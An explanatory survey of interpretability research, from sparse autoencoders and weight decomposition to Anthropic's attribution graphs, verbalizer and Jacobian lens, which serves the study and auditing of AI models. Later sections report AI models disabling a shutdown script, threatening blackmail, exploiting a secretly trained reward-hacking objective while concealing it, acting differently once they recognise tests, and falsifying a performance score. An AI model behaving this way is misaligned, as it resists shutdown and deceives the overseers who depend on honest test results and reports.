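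### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published a method in May 2026 that starts with an ordinary model and divides its weights into simpler pieces. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix of weights W as a sum,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent with two lists of numbers, u and v. If the incoming activations are x, the first subcomponent adds (v₁ · x)u₁ to the output. The more strongly the pattern v₁ appears in x, the more of the pattern u₁ it adds.

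There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Training favours a split in which each token needs as few subcomponents as possible. A second network estimates which ones are necessary, and the model must give nearly the same output when the others are fully or partly removed, in any combination. Without this last condition, one could invent a separate subcomponent for every sentence in the training data and switch on only that one, reproducing the model's output perfectly without explaining how the model works. The researchers can't try every combination, so they test random ones and search for the most damaging ones.

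They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and used the method to divide it into about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were necessary at each position in a text. Many of the subcomponents respond to recognisable things, such as opening brackets or the word "it".

The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows why the search for damaging combinations matters. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In a simple ablation test, six subcomponents seem to be enough to produce this answer. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others respond to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. When the researchers used the stricter test, which searches for damaging combinations, they needed 150 subcomponents.

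| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability in the most damaging combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part account is easy to read but misleading, because it leaves out whatever normally suppresses competing answers. This omission is also why both small versions favour "her" more strongly than the full model does. Braun and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits. Wang and colleagues found a version of it in 2022, when they searched for the worst set of heads and found a large gap that random selections had missed. Even the 150-part account is incomplete, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

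They also used the method to edit the model, changing what one subcomponent writes when it responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, so that the model would produce a surprised face. For comparison, they used LoRA, a common black-box form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights from examples. With 10 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it caused less in both places. The result is modest for the method, because the researchers had picked an edit that suited it and knowing the mechanism still helped only when examples were scarce.

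### What carried over and what is still unexplained

Methods have carried over from GPT-2 small better than particular circuits have. Path patching and related techniques worked on Chinchilla, and induction heads appear in many transformers. But when Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that most directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name. The explanation for GPT-2 small would have needed substantial changes to fit the larger model.

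Even the choice of parts may need revising. Wang and colleagues treated each attention head as a unit, but Braun and colleagues found that several heads in their model jointly attend to the previous token. Other researchers had already applied an earlier form of parameter decomposition to one layer of GPT-2 small, but they did not test it against the most damaging combinations.

Progress on new circuits was slow for several years. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, wrote that the Mary and John circuit "remains the most interesting circuit we've found in any language model". He thought researchers should by then have mapped many circuits in models with 7 billion weights, and his own search for the circuit behind refusals in a smaller model, Gemma 2B, had found little. The Mary and John circuit is now so well known that it may be a poor test for AI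 agents that look for circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 refers to published work when describing the circuit's main groups of heads, though it credits Anthropic instead of Redwood.

The circuit's 87 per cent was measured on one type of sentence and leaves the work of the neurons unexplained, so it is not the share of GPT-2 small that people understand. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic complains more generally that existing explanations account for too little of what makes models perform well.

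Braun and colleagues measure how well their decomposition reproduces a whole language model, though not GPT-2. They test how well the decomposed model predicts text, then find the point in the original model's training when it predicted equally well. With all the subcomponents switched on, the decomposed model predicts as well as the original did after 82 per cent of its training. With only the subcomponents judged necessary for each token, the figure is 8 to 12 per cent, depending on the cut-off. With the unnecessary ones removed partly and at random, it is 27 per cent.

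These percentages exaggerate what is missing in one respect, because a model learns fastest at the start and gains little from most of its later training. The original model's average prediction error is 2.71 in the units used for training, and the strictest cut-off raises it only to 3.02. But the percentages also count a subcomponent as explained once the method has isolated it, even if nobody knows what it does. Researchers disagree about whether full explanation is a sensible goal. Nanda, who explained the network that adds, told Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

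## Sparse autoencoders: a large research investment that one laboratory cut back

The interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on a single method, the sparse autoencoder. Anthropic and OpenAI invested in it too. Researchers hoped it would find the parts of a language model automatically, so that they would not have to search for circuits one behaviour at a time. Google DeepMind cut back this research in March 2025, after simpler methods had done as well or better on several practical tests.

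### More features than neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts of a network to study first, but most have no single meaning. One neuron in a small language model at Anthropic responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) suggests that superposition is one cause. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons.

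Two neurons can store three features if the features rarely occur together. Suppose feature A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), like three clock hands a third of a turn apart. Multiplying each neuron's current value by a feature's value for that neuron and adding the two products gives the feature's reading, with a negative total counted as zero. When only B is present, B reads 1 and A and C read 0. When B and C are present together, the neurons' values are (−1, 0), and B and C each read only 0.5. When all three are present, their values cancel out and every feature reads 0. The first neuron's value changes with every feature, so its meaning is unclear to anyone who studies it alone.

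Anthropic first tried to train networks without superposition by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons still had mixed meanings, and Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features each predict a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the network predicts that token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. Bricken and colleagues instead left the language model unchanged and trained a second network to separate its features.

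### How the second network works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list f, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)  and  x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here W is a matrix of weights, b and c are fixed offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of f gives the strength of one feature, and the matching d is that feature's pattern of activations. Training adjusts all of these except x and f, which vary with the text, to minimise

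‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that pushes the entries of f towards zero. The autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what an entry stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

The penalty also shrinks the feature strengths that the autoencoder records. If one feature is present at strength 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, it records a strength of 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries for each token. This stops the shrinkage, but the autoencoder still discards whatever doesn't fit into k entries.

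### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the transformer's activations, and studied a set of 4,096 features in detail. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable. They also looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, like test error for most networks, and found nothing satisfactory. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against.

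The laboratories still scaled the method up quickly. In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to apply autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features that year, but about 22 million of these were dead, meaning they had stopped responding to any text. In June Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published one with 16 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. Only 7 per cent of its features were dead.

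To measure what this autoencoder missed, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. A common measure at the time compared the resulting damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and by that measure the autoencoder preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as the modified GPT-4 did, which was 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had needed. This measure exaggerates what the autoencoder missed, as does a similar one that Braun and colleagues later used.

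Larger autoencoders had smaller errors, but a larger language model needed a larger autoencoder to reach the same error. The researchers found that their fitted error curves levelled off above zero, and suggested that some of the remaining error might be unstructured noise.

### Tests against simpler methods

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether an autoencoder is useful, so researchers began to test the method on practical tasks. One was unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model without harming it in other ways. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models from Google, using multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. To rule out lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answers, which left 172 of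 1,273 questions for one model.

One feature in that model responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. The model correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats with more than 99 per cent confidence, and setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. When the researchers forced the feature to about −20 wherever it was active, the model became equally confident of a wrong answer. An autoencoder never produces a negative value, so this may have disrupted the model more than it removed knowledge. Farrell and colleagues checked this by pushing the activations in random directions. In one Gemma model, random directions were much less effective than the real features, but in the other they worked just as well.

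They then compared the method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text. Both methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The autoencoder did more harm than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. One model also behaved oddly after RMU, answering "A" to 62 per cent of the questions. A later paper, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), reports that autoencoders can unlearn well if the intervention depends on the context instead of applying wherever a chosen feature is active. The poor result of 2024 was therefore partly due to a crude use of the features.

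Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues published a much broader test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in February 2025. They collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each set, they used five standard methods to train classifiers on a language model's activations, and trained other classifiers on up to 128 autoencoder features. They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on held-back examples. With plenty of training data, this practitioner would have chosen the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 sets, and would have done slightly worse on average than someone with only the five standard methods.

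The researchers had expected autoencoders to help when training data was scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some examples were mislabeled. The autoencoder brought no average improvement in any of these cases, even with as few as two training examples. On eight tasks with a distribution shift, such as from English to another language, a standard classifier generally did better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's commentary, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier.

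In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published Google DeepMind's own test, which involved detecting prompts from users who want help causing harm. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe that used all the activations at one point in the model. They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training data.

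The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to trick the model into complying. The test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The score was the probability that a classifier would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

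The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier that combined about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

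Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently failed to reconstruct some of the information that helps to recognise harmful intent in new settings.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment depended on a separate assumption, that classifiers generalise better when they use few concepts. Without it, even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. On this view, a fairer test would use the features to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. Both objections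 are reasonable for the classifiers that used only a few features, but they explain the reconstruction result less well, because that probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Autoencoders were more useful when researchers did not know in advance what they wanted to find. While preparing the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues looked at the autoencoder features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting the punctuation. The team corrected the data, which probably also helped the linear probe that later beat the autoencoder.

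In another project, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, supervised by Google DeepMind's team, were studying why language models invent facts. Without looking for them, they found features that tracked whether the model had information about the person or thing in the text. These features also affected what the model did. Changing them could make it invent an answer where it would normally reply that it didn't know, or reply that it didn't know something simple.

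Marks and his colleagues used autoencoder features to correct a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender. They identified the features related to gender and removed them, without needing examples in which gender and occupation varied independently. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in such cases, where the data a probe would need is hard to collect. One of the DeepMind researchers doubted that such cases would arise often, since the effort put into interpretability could go into collecting data instead.

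Simpler methods later matched several of these successes. Deleting gendered words also worked well on the occupation task. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly. Researchers had used autoencoders to uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, but searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. The discovery about known and unknown people is better evidence for autoencoders, because a probe can only find a distinction that someone has already thought of.

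### Google DeepMind's two decisions

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. They planned to keep the method as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, but thought it unlikely to transform the field and suspected that researchers had invested too much in it. One team member told Marks that the harmful-intent test was only part of the reason. Other practical tests had failed, the features had many defects, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. The team member argued that good uses should have been easier to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

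In the investment formula, b was already small for any task with labelled examples, because a linear probe takes little compute to train. F was large, and s was low for the trained autoencoders themselves, because each one describes the activations of one model, usually at one layer. The techniques for training autoencoders carried over to new models much better than the lists of features did.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further in the second decision and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explained that the team would now choose problems that bear directly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The team wants its research to produce useful results within about ten years, and especially values results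 within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon.

The team also wants every project to have a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the real goal on future ones. In one example, some researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and others try to discover what it is. The team regrets having judged its autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity for much of 2024. It improved both but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. Six months of this work taught it little about whether the method would succeed, while the practical tests were far more informative.

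The team also gives technical reasons. Larger autoencoders keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones left as error, so the error can't be only noise. The team sees no sign that it will disappear. Self-repair, which made the most important heads in GPT-2 small look dispensable, still distorts the results of experiments that remove parts of a model. Models such as the weight-sparse transformers are easier to interpret, but the team sees no sign that they will become efficient enough to replace the best ordinary models.

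Google DeepMind now recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it is a black-box one. In one investigation, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was solving a series of mathematics problems and learned that requesting the next one would cause it to be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it, although its behaviour might have suggested a drive for self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations. Similarly, when Anthropic needed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, a pattern derived from one pair of prompts worked better than autoencoder features.

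The team did not abandon the method in either decision. It still describes complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, and later in December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of autoencoders.

### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

Other researchers disagreed about whether the whole field deserved less investment. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the way to something like an MRI scan for AI models. He hoped they would succeed before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the returns from more than a decade of such research had been "roughly nonexistent".

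Their main argument is that a language model is a complex system, in which a vast number of weak connections together produce behaviour that no single part shows. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use might fill a page. If such a short explanation were accurate, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, in which a model is most likely to do something dangerous. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly compares large networks to organisms, and quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that the networks have the elegance of biology, not of mathematics or physics. Olah evidently doesn't think this makes the work futile, since he co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*.

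Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks to the atmosphere, noting that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. But meteorologists' physical models are still mechanistic, with masses of air as their parts instead of molecules. The comparison is therefore a reason to look for mechanisms at a suitable scale rather than to give up on them. Autoencoders already work above the smallest scale, because each feature is a pattern across many neurons.

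Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because their average behaviour determines a gas's pressure and temperature, but nobody has shown that a few summary quantities capture a language model in the same way. Autoencoder features were a promising candidate, but the harmful-intent test suggests that what they leave out can matter, especially in unfamiliar situations. This supports the warning about unusual cases. Google DeepMind's team similarly thinks that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on the tail.

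The argument about length is weaker because it applies to explaining everything a model does, and people often need to explain only one behaviour. Nanda's network used roughly 226,000 weights to add two numbers, but a one-line formula describes most of what it does, so training evidently doesn't always find the smallest network for a task.

The claim about returns is also too strong. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for examining image networks to build the best classifier of its day, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a family of language models that don't rely on attention. But none of the examples came from autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop. It finds patterns of activations for broad properties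 such as honesty and strengthens or suppresses them. Like a linear probe, it can be useful without explaining how the model produces those patterns.

### Understanding that outlasts the current models

Four days after Google DeepMind's second announcement, Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and inspect its state. Programmers without one add lines that print individual values, and they learn only a little from each run. With a debugger, they often find at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects this to matter most when two hypotheses can't be distinguished by outward behaviour, such as whether a model is well-meaning or only pretending to be.

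Gao's second argument, which is close to Wentworth's, is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will still apply to it. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning. Knowing why gives them a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. Gao also rejects the idea that only practical tasks give useful feedback. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing the network's activations with the values it predicts and measuring how much worse the network performs.

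One commenter answered that no person could hold a full explanation in mind, because reality is very detailed and AI systems take in much of that detail. A programmer using Gao's debugger wouldn't have to, since they would inspect only the part that matters for the current fault. But the objection does apply to the stated goal of fully understanding networks, and the commenter suggested that a plan for debugging would look quite different. The commenter still wanted research like Gao's to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to future systems.

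Another commenter argued that practical methods are limited because correcting a model whenever a detector finds a bad sign can also train the model to hide that sign. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. This commenter considered research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of work by AI systems, which allows much more time than Google DeepMind's standard.

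A commenter whom others in the discussion call Richard also objected to Google DeepMind's time limit. He asked readers to imagine Isaac Newton or Charles Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The discovery of Neptune gives his objection some support. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravitation to find the planet 159 years after Newton published it, and nobody could have planned for that when he was developing the law.

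But people remember Newton because he succeeded, so his example is little evidence of how many equally patient efforts failed. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to support. They think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. Long projects can also be tested often. Kepler could compare each attempt with recorded observations during his ten years of work on Mars.

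Work towards complete explanations continued elsewhere in 2026, including ARC's collection of small networks in January and Goodfire's method for splitting up weights in May.

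## Claude models: what can be learned before the next model arrives

Companies replace their language models so often that an explanation of one may be out of date before it is useful. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a capabilities index. The lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. Anthropic studies its own Claude models, sometimes before releasing them, so its work is a good test of how much researchers can learn in the time available.

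### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model, in October 2024. On 27 March 2025, while the model was still in regular use, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) described how it arrives at particular answers.

Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the neurons' output from their input instead of rebuilding the input. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

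For each prompt, the researchers replace the neurons with these features. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They add back any difference between the features' output and the neurons' output as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, delete whatever contributes little, and group the remaining features by meaning.

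The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised from a similar sentence. In the graph, however, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

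In another prompt, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

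Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An experienced user could often see the main mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it could take longer. Anthropic says elsewhere that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of work. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each useful graph takes four to eight hours before checking. That is a large improvement on the Mary and John circuit, since Wang's team published its account almost four years after OpenAI released GPT-2 small. But a graph explains only one output and shows only a fraction of the computation behind it.

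Lindsey's team describes the approach as doing work upfront to make later analysis easy, which is Wentworth's argument on a small scale. The upfront work is training the transcoder, whose features are specific to one model, so most of it probably has to be repeated for the next model.

A graph also describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Interventions on the original can expose such differences, but some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers fix the activations in the layers up to a chosen point. Any direct effects before that point therefore match the graph automatically, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's final output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

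*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this type of transcoder on a toy network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a circuit with several steps with a sum of single-step circuits, which matched the network's behaviour but hid the steps the network actually took. The same error could have produced the direct path from Dallas to Austin in the Dallas graph. The path through Texas is better supported, because changing the state changed the answer.

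### A model with a hidden objective

An attribution graph starts from an answer someone has chosen to explain, but an auditor often doesn't know which answers to examine. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this problem into a game in which teams had to discover an objective that other researchers had trained into a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited biases outside the 47. For example, when asked for a poem, it usually added a second poem about having written the first.

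Three of the four teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This shows that access helped, but not which kind of access mattered. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data. That helps a developer who has the data, but it is less useful when the relevant examples are extremely rare or when no particular examples caused the behaviour.

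Lindsey and colleagues later used attribution graphs to study how the same model pursued its objective. Features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. Suppressing them reduced the probability of the second poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers already knew what the objective was, so this result helps explain the behaviour but doesn't show that the graphs could have detected it.

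### Suppressing the recognition of tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic checked for this by suppressing a pattern of activations associated with recognising tests and running the tests again. Measured misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 per cent.

One intervention was enough to show that the original score of zero was too reassuring. This did not require knowing how the model recognises a test, or how that recognition changes its answers. The exact size of the increase is less certain, since changing activations can disrupt a model in other ways, as happened in some of the unlearning experiments.

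A black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic and see whether behaviour changes, but testers then have to guess which details reveal to the model that it is being tested. Suppressing the pattern avoids that guess, provided the pattern represents what researchers think it does. In the audit, partial understanding was useful immediately, because Anthropic had the result by the time it released the model.

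### Explanations written by a second network

Attribution graphs take hours to read. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained it for several Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

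The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives the activations h from one layer at one position in a text and writes an explanation. The second receives only the explanation and produces an estimate of the activations, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error)/(average squared distance of h from its mean).

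The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the second network always guessed the average activation.

This formula doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. The researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 so that they would start out using plain language. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be considering at that point in a text, which they concede introduced unknown biases. They later checked for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

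The explanations still contain many false statements. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean history mentioned a chronicle that was not in the passage. The rate of such errors hardly changed during training. Statements were more reliable when they described a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and try to confirm those themes by other methods.

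Despite these errors, the tool helped solve a practical problem before Opus 4.6 came out. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the tool's explanations referred to Russian well before anything in the question plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training questions into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

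Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took explanations from 50 random positions in each response and counted the response if any explanation indicated that the model had recognised a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations.

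These percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they are not estimates of how often the model recognises a test. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the tool flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model wrote about being tested, because the 50 positions usually didn't include the relevant passage.

The tool also takes a lot of computation. The main stage of training it for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took 36 hours on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token text would require generating about five million tokens.

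### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published another tool, the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes tests of it, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later. For a single prompt, these effects form a table of slopes called a Jacobian. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises a number in the final layer by 0.02, the corresponding entry is 0.2. The slopes vary with the context, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 prompts:

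J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying the activations h by J estimates what they contribute to the final layer. The model's output weights then turn this estimate into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output.

When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that in another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The four answers evidently drew on a shared representation of the country.

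In a larger test, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. They also split a fuller representation of each concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

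Some of this advantage is built in, because the method selects patterns for their effect on the model's output. The spider and France tests are more informative, since the researchers changed an intermediate step and the model still had to compute the answer.

The lens also supports the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in the ordinary test, but it sometimes did after the researchers turned off the patterns associated with recognising tests.

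The lens lists only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers are working on extensions. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the patterns it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. An older and simpler method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output weights directly. It finds much of the same structure, but less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

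### Whether a readout counts as understanding

A natural language autoencoder uses a second network, the verbalizer, to describe a network's activations in sentences. These sentences aren't a mechanistic model of the first network, and nobody understands the verbalizer either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it "fundamentally a black box". They cannot tell which part of the activations led to a particular sentence, and its sentences might include conclusions that the activations don't contain.

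People rely on many instruments they don't understand, but usually after checking the readings against known cases. The verbalizer has passed only some of these checks. Researchers can compare its statements about a text with the text itself. They can't look up whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, so they tried making recognition more or less likely. The verbalizer's output indicated recognition more often when they strengthened the relevant pattern of activations, and generally less often when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the output contains real information, although any single sentence may still be wrong.

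A readout can also lead to a mechanistic explanation. In one test of Opus 4.6, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculating tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's sentences suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers tested this idea with an attribution graph, which showed features for both answers, with those for 491 influencing the output more strongly.

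Some of the verbalizer's sentences in that case also mentioned deception. These appeared only where the model gave its answer, not earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Words from a Jacobian lens need similarly careful interpretation. When Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during an audit, the lens showed "manipulation", which Anthropic treats as a sign of the model's intentions. But the word might equally reflect the model's recognition of what the text described.

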